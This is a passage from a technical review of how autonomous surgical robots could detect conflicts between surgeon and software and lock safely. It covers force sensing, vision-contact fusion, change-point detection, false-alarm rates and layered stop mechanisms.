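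Even the range of the sensors is unclear. *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* (Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues, 2025) describes 6.5 newtons as the threshold above which the system does not quantify force. But Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama (2026) extracted peaks of more than 36 newtons from the system's logs for *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*. The two teams may have used different data or settings. A designer would have to resolve this before building a lock that relies on these sensors, because a sensor that stops measuring at 6.5 newtons can't distinguish a firm pull from one that tears tissue.

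The evidence that feedback reduces force is better. Servais and colleagues randomly assigned 29 surgeons with little robotic experience to suture with or without feedback, on models and pig tissue. Those with feedback applied an average of 1.96 newtons, against 2.53 without, and made half as many errors (0.44 per exercise instead of 0.88). Kneuertz and colleagues also found lower force with feedback in 444 chest operations in the United States, with a median of 1.79 newtons when feedback was off and 1.32 on the high setting. However, the surgeons chose their own settings, so gentler surgeons or easier tasks may explain some of the difference. Both papers have co-authors from Intuitive, and neither study tracked patients' outcomes.

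Nishi and colleagues studied 13 rectal cancer operations by a single surgeon. For one of the two instruments they analysed, the median peak force was 36 newtons with feedback off, 19 on low and 10 on medium. Feedback was off in only three operations, the surgeon's first with the new robot, so practice may explain part of the drop. Nishi and colleagues call the feedback a "safety brake", but the surgeon still has to reduce the force.

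Less force is not always safer. In the 53-patient clinical study behind the 2024 clearance, more patients than expected returned to hospital with vaginal bleeding. There were only two readmissions among 21 gynaecological patients, but the labelling now rules out the force feedback needle driver for hysterectomy and for myomectomy, the removal of fibroids. The FDA summary does not give a cause, but surgeons who felt the resistance may have tied their stitches too loosely. A lock that treated high force as a sign of error could cause a similar problem by interrupting a surgeon who was deliberately pulling a stitch tight.

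### Estimating force and contact from images

Most surgical robots have no force sensors in their instruments, so researchers have tried to estimate force from camera images. Zhang, Wu and colleagues at Vanderbilt University reconstructed the tissue from stereo video and followed 256 points on it as a da Vinci instrument pulled (*Object-Centered Reconstruction for Vision-Based 3D Force Estimation*, 2026). A neural network then estimated the force from the points' positions and speeds. Describing the points relative to the tissue instead of the camera roughly halved the error when the researchers turned the tissue or moved the camera.

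The typical error was 0.77 newtons on rubber gloves and 1.30 newtons on pig colon. The colon test involved strong pulls, so its error was only about 9% of the force range. But 1.30 newtons is nearly as much as the median force in the chest operations that Kneuertz and colleagues analysed, so the method could miss an ordinary touch or report one that never happened. The colon data consisted of about three minutes of video of two samples from one section of bowel. The method also processed only about one frame per second, mostly because of the depth calculation, and an instrument moving at 10 millimetres per second travels a centimetre between frames at that rate.

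Detecting whether the instrument is touching anything is easier. *Transferable Tool-Tissue Contact Detection from Stereo Depth in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, reduced each stereo image to a single number, the smallest distance between the instrument and the surrounding surface. A statistical model with six parameters then estimated the probability of contact from the current and earlier frames.

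The researchers trained this model on a silicone cup and tested it on the cup, a model kidney, a model liver and a rubber glove. It averaged 0.93 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false contacts. A neural network that directly classified the colour images scored 0.96 on the cup but averaged only 0.32 across all four. On the kidney and liver, it still ranked the frames almost correctly by likelihood of contact, but its probabilities rarely reached the threshold set on the cup. A lock with a threshold tuned on one organ could fail on another in the same way.

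The distance method found nearly every contact, and on average 87% of the frames it labelled as contact were correct. Some of the other 13% may have been light touches, because in three of the four tests the researchers counted a touch as contact only if its force was above 2 newtons. All the tests used artificial models without blood or smoke.

### Combining the two senses

Force sensors and cameras tend to detect different problems. *Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts* (Willibald, Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) combined them on robots doing household and industrial tasks. One detector learned normal forces and movements from successful demonstrations and flagged deviations larger than any in its training data. The other used a camera to check whether the scene matched the current stage of the task, so it could notice, for example, liquid outside a cup. The combination cut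 detection delay by 60% compared with the individual detectors.

Their system uses the more confident detector's answer. If the camera detector reports a normal scene with a confidence of 0.8 and the force detector reports an anomaly with a confidence of 0.7, the system reports a normal scene. This is reasonable for pouring a drink, but in surgery the disagreement is itself a warning, and a locking system should probably take it into account instead of discarding the less confident answer.

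In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), general-purpose robots with touch sensors but no wrist camera succeeded more often on three contact-heavy tasks than robots with that extra camera but no touch sensors. The researchers used one type of robot and trained each policy once. Their results suggest that vision is most useful for guiding the approach and touch is most useful after contact, when the tool often hides the point of contact.

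Surgical research has mostly combined vision with movement data instead. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2026) added instrument movements and written descriptions of errors to video. This improved F1 scores for detecting surgeons' technical errors by up to 5% on one dataset and 16.6% on another. The paper did not look for contradictions between sensors.

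### A test for two estimates of one surface

A force in newtons and an image in pixels have no common unit. To compare them, the robot needs a quantity that it can estimate from both, such as the position of a tissue surface. The camera provides one estimate, x_v. Touch provides another, x_t, which is the position of the instrument's tip at the moment the force begins to rise. The robot can then calculate a normalised gap:

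z = |x_v − x_t| / √(σ_v² + σ_t²)

Here σ_v and σ_t are the typical errors (standard deviations) of vision and touch. The formula adds their squares because the variances of independent errors add. Willibald and colleagues apply the same idea to several measurements at once, using the Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose vision has a typical error of 2 millimetres and touch one of 0.5 millimetres. The combined error is √(4 + 0.25), or about 2.06 millimetres. If the camera places the surface 4 millimetres from where the instrument meets it, z is 4 / 2.06, or about 1.9. A robot that raises an alarm only when z exceeds 3 will ignore this gap and any other below about 6.2 millimetres.

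That is too insensitive if the surgeon wants to stay 6 millimetres away from an artery, because the reconstruction could be wrong by the whole safety margin without setting off the alarm. If errors follow a bell curve and the reconstructed surface is off by exactly 6 millimetres, the test will miss the error slightly more than half the time.

Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch gaps above 4.1 millimetres. But random error alone would then trigger the alarm in about 4.6% of comparisons instead of 0.3%, and a robot may make many comparisons in one operation. Halving the camera's error to 1 millimetre would help more, reducing the smallest detectable gap from 6.2 to 3.4 millimetres at the original threshold. Cutting the error of touch from 0.5 to 0.1 millimetres would only reduce it to 6.0, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the camera.

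The test also becomes less sensitive as conditions get worse. If smoke raises the camera's error to 5 millimetres and the software correctly updates σ_v, the robot will ignore gaps of up to 15 millimetres. A low z can therefore mean that touch and vision agree, or that one of them is too inaccurate to reveal a disagreement. The robot needs a second rule to tell these cases apart. For a 6-millimetre margin and a threshold of 3, it should treat vision as unusable whenever σ_v exceeds about 1.9 millimetres, which would narrowly rule out the 2-millimetre camera in the example.

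The formula does not account for some errors. Soft tissue gives way before the force becomes measurable, so a touch measurement may place the surface too deep. The instrument also covers the spot it is touching, so the software must use an earlier image, and breathing may have moved the organ since then. An error in aligning the camera with the robot's arms shifts every comparison in the same direction, which can create a false gap or hide a real one.

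The robot could compare forces instead of positions, but current methods are too imprecise to make this very useful. Combining the 1.30-newton error from images of pig colon with a 0.4-newton error from a shaft sensor gives an error of about 1.36 newtons. If the threshold were three times this combined error, the robot would ignore differences below 4.1 newtons, which is more than twice the median force in the chest operations. These figures are rough because the two errors come from different experiments.

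### When the senses disagree and when the commands do

Vision and touch can disagree without any conflict between surgeon and software, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the camera shows 7 millimetres of free space ahead of the instrument while the force sensor registers firm contact. The two readings disagree, with a z of 3.4, even if the surgeon and the software are both commanding the instrument forward. In another case, vision and touch may place the bile duct in the same spot while the surgeon pulls away from it and the software advances, with their commands nearly 180 degrees apart.

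A robot that checks for both kinds of disagreement can distinguish four situations. The responses in this table are proposals based on the evidence above, and no published trial appears to have tested them together.

| | Commands agree | Commands conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Senses agree** | Nothing suggests an error, though surgeon and software may share one. Continue within the usual force and distance limits. | The measurements are probably sound, so the dispute is likely to be about the goal or a slip of the hand. The senses alone cannot settle who is wrong. Pause the software's motion, keep blocking movements that break a fixed limit, and ask the surgeon. |
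| **Senses disagree** | A sensor, the alignment or the map is probably wrong, and surgeon and software may both be relying on it. Stop advancing and check again, for example after cleaning the lens. | The software is the main suspect if it plans from the sense that has failed. Stop its motion, warn the surgeon which sense is in doubt, and permit only slow manual movement until the senses agree again. |

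Hulin and colleagues provide some support for the response to a double disagreement. They describe a robot that gradually shifts control from the software to the human as its measurements become noisier, and back as they improve. In the example with 7 millimetres of apparent free space, the software would keep advancing because its map is empty, while a surgeon who felt the contact would pull back. The force reading supports the surgeon, and comparing the commands alone would not reveal this.

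Surgeons look through the same camera as the software, so smoke or blood can cause both to make mistakes. In experiments that Cho and colleagues review, people who checked the alignment between a scan and X-ray images judged the size of errors better than chance, but not well enough to verify the alignment reliably. Without force feedback, which provides a second source of evidence, a surgeon may have no better information than the software.

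The table also depends on its thresholds. If the gap in the example were 4 millimetres instead of 7, z would be 1.9 and the robot would register touch and vision as agreeing. It would then treat the surgeon's withdrawal as a dispute about the goal, even though the cause was still a faulty map. The robot could also make the opposite mistake if a jump in cable friction looked like contact while the instrument was moving through open space. It would then stop an advance that both the surgeon and the software had correctly commanded.

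## Deciding when a disagreement is real

The opposition between two commands and the gap between touch and vision both change many times a second. The robot needs a rule for deciding from these measurements whether there is a real conflict before it locks. The rule must be sensitive enough to catch real conflicts promptly, but not so sensitive that it causes false stops, in which the robot locks without a real conflict. Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. The aim, according to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), is to detect a change as quickly as possible while keeping the risk of a false detection tolerable.

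No published study appears to have tested such rules on conflicts between a surgeon and autonomous software. The evidence comes from related problems, such as surgeons' errors, robot failures and hospital alarms, and gives only a rough idea of how well a conflict detector would work.

### Limits, delays and running sums

Let d_k be the k-th measurement of disagreement. The simplest rule is a fixed limit, L:

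alarm if d_k > L

Checking each measurement against a limit catches a large disagreement at the first measurement. But it also reacts to a single faulty reading, and it misses a disagreement that stays just below the limit, however long it lasts.

Adding a delay removes the briefest alarms. The robot then locks only if d_k exceeds L for a set number of measurements in a row. Some alarms on hospital patient monitors already work this way. Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, analysed 6,571 alarms from operations on 562 patients in Helsinki. They estimated that a further 10-second delay might remove up to 42% of the alarms for low blood oxygen and 55% of those for a slow heartbeat, but only 11% of those for low blood pressure. (One of the authors works for the monitors' manufacturer.)

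Changing the alarm limit can reduce the number of alarms more than changing the delay. In *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization*, which covers 3,430 patients, doubling the delay from 20 to 40 seconds cut the predicted number of low-oxygen alarms by 44%. Keeping the delay at 20 seconds and lowering the limit from 85% to 83% oxygen saturation cut it by 60%.

A surgical robot cannot wait nearly as long as a patient monitor. An instrument moving at 5 millimetres per second travels 5 centimetres in ten seconds. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), an assembly robot uses a 2-second rule to dismiss brief signs of a person's intention as passing movements. Even in 2 seconds, the surgical instrument would travel a centimetre.

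The wait can also depend on the size of the disagreement. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* describes a "Smart Alarm Delay" on Philips monitors that takes account of both how far and how long a reading has been over the limit. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does something similar with a running total:

S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + d_k − b)

alarm if S_k > τ

At each step, the robot adds the new measurement to the total and subtracts b, an allowance for ordinary disagreement. Small excesses accumulate until the total passes the threshold τ. When the disagreement returns to normal, the total falls back to zero.

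Suppose the robot measures ten times a second how fast the software's command opposes the surgeon's, and the normal average is 0.5 millimetres per second. Let L be 3, b be 1 and τ be 5, and let the delay rule require three readings in a row above L. With these invented settings, the rules respond as follows:

| Opposing speed | Fixed limit | Limit with delay | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reading of 5 mm/s | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
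| Steady 2 mm/s | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm at 6th reading |
| Alternating 5 and 1 mm/s | Alarm at 1st reading | No alarm | Alarm at 3rd reading |
| Steady 6 mm/s | Alarm at 1st reading | Alarm at 3rd reading | Alarm at 2nd reading |

Only the cumulative sum detects the steady opposing motion of 2 millimetres per second, which adds 1 to the total at each reading. Each reading covers a tenth of a second, so the threshold of 5 corresponds to half a millimetre of opposing travel beyond the allowance.

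The allowance b has to be larger than the normal average. If b were 0.4 in this example, the total would grow by about 0.1 per reading during normal use and trigger a false alarm within about five seconds. Raising the threshold only postpones such an alarm (*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, 2017).

*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) notes that, with a well-chosen allowance, the method gives the best possible trade-off between the average time to a false alarm and the worst-case delay. However, the classic proof assumes that the measurements are independent and that their statistics are known both before and after the change. A surgical robot meets neither condition, partly because nobody knows in advance what a conflict will look like.

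A robot could instead learn during the operation how much disagreement is normal for a particular surgeon. But it might then gradually learn to treat a slowly developing conflict as normal. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports this weakness in a cumulative-sum method for detecting changes with groups of small robots. The method can work less well as measurements taken after the change are added to its reference.

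### Learned classifiers

These rules all reduce the disagreement to one number. A learned classifier can use many measurements at once, such as positions, speeds, forces and video. Engineers train it on recordings that people have labelled as normal or erroneous, and it estimates the probability p_k that the latest stretch of data contains an error. The decision is then another fixed limit:

alarm if p_k > c

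A classifier can detect combinations that no individual limit would flag, such as a grip slightly too open during a movement slightly too fast. But it is likely to miss errors unlike its training data, and there are few recordings of real conflicts to train it on.

Some human signals are hard to tell apart even with good data. The classifier in *TATIC* (2026) classifies a person's pushes on a robot arm that is taking apart objects on a desk. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, was 0.95 for pushes meaning "switch". It was lower for "guide" (0.86) and "yield" (0.88), because people signal both by pushing sideways. A surgical robot could have the same trouble telling a small correction from an objection.

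Detectors that analyse surgical video have a similar limitation. According to *CARES* (2025), they can recognise an error but struggle to identify its type. A lock would often require that information, because a slip of the hand and a faulty map of the anatomy require different responses.

### Limits for each surgical step

Opening the gripper is correct when the surgeon is putting a needle down and an error when the surgeon is carrying it. Context-aware detectors therefore first recognise the current step of the operation, then apply limits or a classifier specific to that step.

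*Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh, 2019) tested an early version on the Raven II, an open research robot. Five novices used it to move blocks, a stand-in for removing dead tissue, and produced ten fault-free runs. Software divided each run into steps, such as grabbing the block and lifting it. For each step, the detector's limits were the highest and lowest values of the instrument's position and grip in those runs.

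The researchers then simulated faults. In runs with sudden jumps, the detector gave a warning before all ten failures, 1.7 seconds ahead on average, but it also gave a warning in seven of the ten runs that ended without a failure. Widening the limits by one standard deviation eliminated these false alarms, but the detector then missed all ten failures. It predicted all six dropped blocks with either set of limits, more than 11 seconds ahead on average, with one or two false alarms in ten runs. Fixed limits thus worked well for the grip, where normal and dangerous values were far apart, but badly for sudden jumps.

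A year later, *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) replaced the limits with neural networks. One network identified the step of the task from the robot's movements, and a classifier specific to that step checked for errors. The suturing data came from 39 recordings of surgeons practising on models with the da Vinci Research Kit, in which 144 of 793 steps contained an error. The block-moving data came from 115 simulated runs on the Raven II, with and without faults.

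| Task | Detector | F1 | Average time of detection | Errors detected early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | One classifier for all steps | 0.72 | 0.22 s before the error | 35% |
| Suturing | Separate classifier for each step | 0.76 | 0.06 s after | 44% |
| Moving blocks | One classifier for all steps | 0.73 | 0.46 s after | 39% |
| Moving blocks | Separate classifier for each step | 0.88 | 1.69 s after | 28% |

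Recognising the step first made the detector more accurate but slower on average. The 0.06 and 1.69 seconds are both delays after the error, although the term "reaction time" windows in the paper's abstract sounds like advance warning. The timing also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about a second for suturing and nearly six seconds for moving blocks.

The detector's performance varied widely between steps, which the averages don't show. In suturing, it scored 0.90 for passing the needle from one hand to the other and for pulling the thread, where a common error was to let the instrument leave the camera's view. For pushing the needle through tissue, it scored 0.45 and detected errors 2.6 seconds late on average. A lock needs to be most reliable when the instrument is inside tissue, as it is in this step.

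Newer detectors add video. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, from the same laboratory, tested one on two-second windows of data. It scored 0.76 on practice suturing and needle passing, compared with 0.70 for a 2022 detector that used only movement data. The 2020 study labelled errors and divided the recordings differently, so these scores don't show a lack of progress since then.

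The newer detector scored 0.75 on video of real operations, but it classified only 62% of the windows correctly. About 60% of the windows in that dataset contained no error, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right almost as often. Processing took only 36 milliseconds, but a new window started every 1.2 seconds in the tests, so most of the delay would come from waiting for the next window.

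### Predicting the next movement

Model-based detection uses the residual, the gap between predicted and measured motion. If a model predicts from the latest command where the instrument should be a moment later, the residual is:

e_k = |y_k − ŷ_k|

Here ŷ_k is the predicted position and y_k is the measured one. The robot can apply a limit, a delay or a cumulative sum to e_k. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) used cumulative sums of residuals to detect small, lasting faults in an engine. This method took longer to react than checking each measurement would, but it did not raise the risk of false alarms.

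Even a crude model can account for much of the ordinary lag. In the live-pig test in *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms*, the right instrument's tip was typically 1.28 millimetres from its target. A model that expected the tip to arrive 230 milliseconds late reduced the typical difference to 0.28 millimetres. But 5% of the differences still exceeded 3.7 millimetres, so a fixed limit at that distance would flag one measurement in 20 during normal use. The remaining differences grew with the tip's speed, so a limit that rises with speed should work better.

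During the same operation, the robot stalled for 3.7 minutes. The console kept sending commands, but the measured positions of both tips stayed frozen. If the surgeon had moved the hand controls, the residual would have grown at once, revealing a fault rather than a conflict. To find conflicts by prediction, the robot would need a model that instead predicts what a surgeon who agreed with the software would do next. The residual would then be the difference between that prediction and the surgeon's actual command.

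*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the most accurate recent detector. It needs no examples of failure, because its model was trained on successful demonstrations of four tasks, two on a physical da Vinci Research Kit and two in simulation. The model learned to predict what the camera should show next from a few recent images and the commands that followed them. On the physical robot, it predicts about 0.4 seconds ahead. The detector then scores how badly the real image fits the prediction.

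With a camera close to the instrument's tip, the detector caught 306 of 320 failures (95.6%), after an average delay of 0.98 seconds. It raised a false alarm in two of 80 successful runs (2.5%), though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%. Detection fell to 83.4% when the detector did not receive the commands. For example, when the arm carried out commands inaccurately, the full detector caught all 20 failures, but the version without commands caught only 11.

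These results may not carry over to surgery. All the tissue was synthetic or simulated, and the detector found only 46% of failures when it used a fixed camera that viewed the whole workspace. A da Vinci's camera is on a separate arm, so its view could resemble that one or a close-up, depending on how close the surgeon brings it.

Another option is for the software to hand over control when its uncertainty is high. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) studied this on a da Vinci Research Kit, partly to spare the surgeon from constantly watching and guessing what the robot will do next. Huang and colleagues tested an adapted version, which raises an alarm when three separately trained controllers produce different next movements. It caught 32% of failures at the same 2.5% false-alarm rate. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon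 Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) also describes uncertainty-triggered intervention as an immature part of robot safety. Software can be wrong even when its measured uncertainty is low, especially if it has mislabelled the anatomy.

### The smallest detectable deviation

A detector can look very precise before anyone sets its threshold for flagging a deviation. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze and colleagues, 2026) measured how small a deviation a neural network could detect in the Raven II's movement data. Given one normal stretch of data and one with an abrupt deviation equivalent to 0.14 millimetres at the tip, the network would give the abnormal stretch the higher score 90% of the time. That deviation is well below the 1 millimetre that the researchers took as the largest clinically acceptable.

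But that test doesn't require a limit on false alarms. When the researchers fixed the false-alarm rate, at every level their data allowed them to estimate, the network could not reliably detect any size of deviation they tried. The study therefore does not establish the smallest deviation the network can reliably detect at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

The likely reason is that a few normal stretches received very high scores. These hardly affect a comparison of random pairs, but a limit set high enough to avoid false alarms from them misses most real deviations. Even rare high scores matter for a lock, because the detector makes about 15,850 decisions an hour. If one normal stretch in a thousand exceeded the limit, the detector would raise about 16 false alarms an hour.

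### False alarms over a whole operation

Many robots check their sensors even more often. At a thousand checks a second, an hour-long operation involves 3.6 million checks. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the expected number is:

3,600,000 × 0.000001 = 3.6

If each false alarm stopped the robot separately, there would be 3.6 false stops per operation. If the checks were also independent, about 97% of operations would have at least one false stop. The touch and vision test has a limit of three standard deviations, so its false-alarm rate is about 0.27% per comparison. At this speed, that would mean roughly 9,700 false alarms an hour.

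To have only one false stop in ten such operations, the system could make only about one false stop per 36 million checks. If the errors followed a bell curve, the limit would have to be about 5.6 standard deviations. Real sensors tend to produce extreme errors more often than a bell curve predicts, for instance when a cable slips or glare hits the lens, so engineers cannot safely calculate such a limit from the ordinary spread of the data.

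The checks are not independent, however, because an instrument barely moves in a thousandth of a second and each measurement is almost the same as the last. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second supplies the same image to about 33 checks in a row. Many detectors also analyse overlapping stretches of data. In the Raven II study, each stretch shared 25 of its 30 measurements with the next. The raw gap between commanded and reported joint positions in that study had a correlation of 0.997 over time. If that is the correlation between neighbouring measurements, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the 475,200 measurements in an hour of data (132 a second) give only about as much information about the average gap as 700 independent ones.

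Correlation makes false alarms come in bursts. If a typical glitch lasts half a second, it causes 500 false checks in a row but only one stop. There would still be an average of 3.6 false checks an hour, but only one false stop about every 139 hours. The figure of 3.6 stops an hour is therefore closer to a worst case.

Waiting for several consecutive checks to show a disagreement filters out fewer false alarms when the errors are correlated. Suppose 1% of checks falsely show a disagreement. If these errors were independent, the chance that any given three checks in a row were all false would be one in a million. If each false check instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%, which is 8,100 times higher. To remove most false alarms, the delay has to last longer than the typical glitch.

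Huang and colleagues avoided these problems by counting whole runs instead of checks. They recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and set the limit at the largest of those 19 scores. If a new successful run resembles the others, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore has at most a one-in-20 chance of exceeding the limit, no matter how many checks it contains or how strongly they are correlated.

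This method needs a lot of data. To guarantee at most one false stop per 1,000 operations, engineers would need data from at least 999 successful operations, all similar to the future ones. An operation is also much longer than the single tasks that Huang and colleagues tested. If each of the 17 steps in SRT-H's gallbladder procedure had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 35% of procedures would have at least one.

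### How many stops would be justified

The value of a lock also depends on how often real conflicts occur. Suppose there is one in every 100 operations, the lock detects 95% of them, and there is one false stop in every ten operations. Over 1,000 operations, the lock would detect 9.5 of the ten conflicts and cause 100 false stops. The share of stops that were justified would be:

9.5 / (9.5 + 100) ≈ 9%

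All three inputs are illustrative. Nobody appears to have published how often surgeons and autonomous software conflict, because so little autonomous software operates on patients. The 95% is close to Huang and colleagues' result, but their detector identified failed tasks rather than conflicts. The false-stop rate is an assumption.

Better detection would hardly help. Even if the lock caught every conflict, only 9.1% of stops would be justified, compared with 8.7% at a detection rate of 95%. Reducing false stops makes a much larger difference:

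| False stops | Justified stops if 1 in 100 operations has a conflict | Justified stops if 1 in 10 has a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 operations | 9% | 49% |
| 1 per 100 operations | 49% | 90% |
| 1 per 1,000 operations | 90% | 99% |

The same arithmetic applies to published detectors, because researchers usually test them on data in which errors are common. In Yasar and Alemzadeh's suturing data, one of the best classifiers, when given the correct step, flagged 76% of erroneous samples and 27% of normal ones, and 69% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of the samples had been erroneous, fewer than 3% of its alarms would have been correct.

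Surgical teams already hear many unnecessary alarms. Jämsä and colleagues cite studies in which 64 to 80% of alarms during surgery were clinically irrelevant, and in their own data, staff silenced or acknowledged only 19% of alarms. A team cannot ignore a stopped robot the way it can ignore a sound. After repeated false stops, a surgeon might well reset the robot without looking for a cause.

Using two limits could reduce this problem. A sensitive one could briefly pause the software's motion, and the robot could lock fully only if the disagreement continued or a second source of evidence confirmed it. A detector whose alarms are right 9% of the time may be acceptable for a half-second pause in open space, but probably not for a lock that somebody has to reset while the instrument is holding a bleeding vessel.

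## How the actuators are stopped, held and released

Once a detector triggers a lock, the robot has to stop its motors, hold the instrument in place and eventually release it. Engineers have built and tested most of these steps, often on industrial arms adapted for surgery. In those systems, a person or a simple limit triggers the stop, not a conflict detector.

### Three categories of stop

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into categories by what happens to the motors' power. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* explains how these categories apply to its arms, which several research groups use as surgical robots.

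| Category | How the arm stops | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm to rest, then power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm to rest | On |

In a Category 0 stop, the controller can't steer the arm as it slows, so brakes and friction stop it. This is acceptable when the motors or their controller have failed, because steering might make things worse. On these arms, a joint that exceeds its built-in torque limit triggers a Category 0 stop.

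The emergency button triggers a Category 1 stop, which also cuts power to the tool connector at the end of the arm. An external safety device, such as a sensor that detects a person coming too close, triggers a Category 2 stop, which Universal Robots calls a safeguard stop. This stop leaves the tool's power on.

Category 2 is probably the best default for a conflict lock, because the motors are working normally and the instrument may be gripping tissue. A gripper powered through the tool connector could let go during an emergency stop. But a Category 2 stop relies on the motors, position sensors and controller, so the robot also needs a Category 0 or 1 stop in case one of them fails.

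### Holding the arm and cutting the current

An arm without motor power needs brakes to stop gravity from turning its joints. A 1-kilogram instrument half a metre from a horizontal joint exerts a torque of about 1 × 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9 newton-metres, not counting the arm's own weight. In a common design, a spring presses the brake closed and an electromagnet holds it open, so a power failure engages the brake.

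With the power on, the motors can balance this torque and correct small movements. Ge, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARTS*, measured how well this works on a research robot with three industrial arms, two for da Vinci instruments and one for the camera. A stop button, connected through a safety relay to all three arm controllers, triggers a Category 2 stop. While the arms held still, the tool drifted by at most 0.014 millimetres. The tissue may still move against the motionless instrument, for instance as the patient breathes.

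Stopping the arms does not switch off an electrosurgical tool, because its current comes from a separate generator. On ARTS, the surgeon's pedals or the software can switch the current on and off, but the stop button acts only on the arms. Staff have to turn off the generator at its own power switch. If the arms froze while the current was on, the tool would keep heating the same spot.

A lock therefore needs to send separate stop signals to the motors and the generator. The current should probably stop before the motors, or at the same moment, because a live needle continues to burn even at rest. A needle moving at 2 millimetres per second without current pushes only 0.2 millimetres further in a tenth of a second.

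### A robot that removes kidney tumours

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed recent example of layered stops. The robot cuts tumours out of model kidneys cast in a water-based gel from four patients' CT scans. One arm carries a depth camera and an electrosurgical needle, and the other holds the tumour with a vacuum cup. The robot aims to remove a 6-millimetre margin of healthy tissue with the tumour so that no cancer remains.

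The robot first cuts around the tumour, then lifts it and cuts underneath in 3-millimetre steps. Lifting and cutting change the kidney's shape, and the surrounding tissue gradually hides the tumour from the camera, so the robot takes a new image of the surface before each cut. A neural network trained on simulated cuts of the same patient's kidney estimates where the tumour and its margin now lie.

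The robot removed all eight tumours, in 77 cuts, without cutting into any of them. Its average margin error was 1.61 millimetres. A simpler version, which used only one image from the start of the operation, failed in all four attempts. It cut into three tumours, and the human supervisor halted the fourth attempt. A surgeon also removed four tumours successfully, removing less healthy tissue and finishing each operation in about 4 minutes, compared with 12 for the robot. The model kidneys did not bleed, and the robot had open access to them, so these operations were easier than most real ones.

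The robot has four layers of protection:

| Layer | What happens | Who or what triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual cut-off | The arms reject outside commands but hold their pose. Unplugging the needle's cable ends the current. | An assistant |
| Program halt | A controlled stop follows within one control period, which is 2 milliseconds for the cutting arm and 8 for the vacuum arm. | The supervisor |
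| Speed limits | The tool moves at no more than 2 mm/s in tissue, 5 mm/s near it and 60 mm/s in free space. | The control software |
| Plan approval | No cut starts until someone approves the plan. A rejection sends the robot back to take a new image. | The supervisor |

Only the speed limits work without a person. In the eight successful operations, the supervisor never needed the program halt but asked for a new plan 20 times, including eight times in one operation. If each request meant rejecting one plan, the supervisor rejected about one in five (20 of 97). The supervisor usually asked because the software had confused the kidney with the background, so its reconstruction differed noticeably from what the supervisor saw.

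These rejections were disagreements between a person and the software that were resolved before the needle moved. So plan approval is a practical alternative to detecting conflicts during movement, at least for a robot that works in short, separate cuts. But the supervisor can't see the hidden part of the tumour either, and a reconstruction that is wrong by a few millimetres may look plausible. Kilmer and colleagues note that surgeons often learn of a cut into the tumour only from the pathology results, hours or days later.

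The program halted only once, in the fourth attempt with the simpler version, when the needle got too close to the vacuum cup but did not collide with it.

### Stopping from outside the software

The kidney robot's program halt works even if its planning software has frozen. The supervisor shuts down the program that sends motion commands. A watchdog in the arm's driver, which is a timer that triggers when a regular signal fails to arrive, then stops the arm. If the planning software had to process the stop request itself, a fault that disabled the plan could also prevent the stop.

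A watchdog detects only missing commands, so it would not catch software that has mislabelled an artery and is sending dangerous commands on time. A conflict detector therefore needs to receive both the surgeon's commands and the software's, and to run independently of that software.

*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent monitor on a humanoid robot that fetches supplies and hands them to a surgeon in a simulated operating room. The monitor stops the robot if it measures abnormal force, excessive joint speed or persistent shaking, and its stop overrides the AI models that plan and carry out the task. It does not compare commands. In tests with a hazard outside the cameras' view, the robot reacted protectively every time with the monitor on and 40% of the time with it off. The researchers report only five such trials.

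ARTS keeps its stop button entirely separate from the software. A conflict detector on its own computer could use the same relay, although Ge and colleagues did not test this. The relay could allow motion only while the detector sends a regular "healthy" signal, so the arms would also stop if the detector crashed. This would prevent the robot from operating without its detector but would cause some extra false stops.

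Universal Robots puts the chance of a dangerous failure in each of its arm's safety functions at less than 1.8 in ten million per hour. That figure does not include errors by an external detector. Running the detector and the planning software on separate computers offers little protection if both rely on the same camera and smoke obscures it.

### Speed limits and command filters

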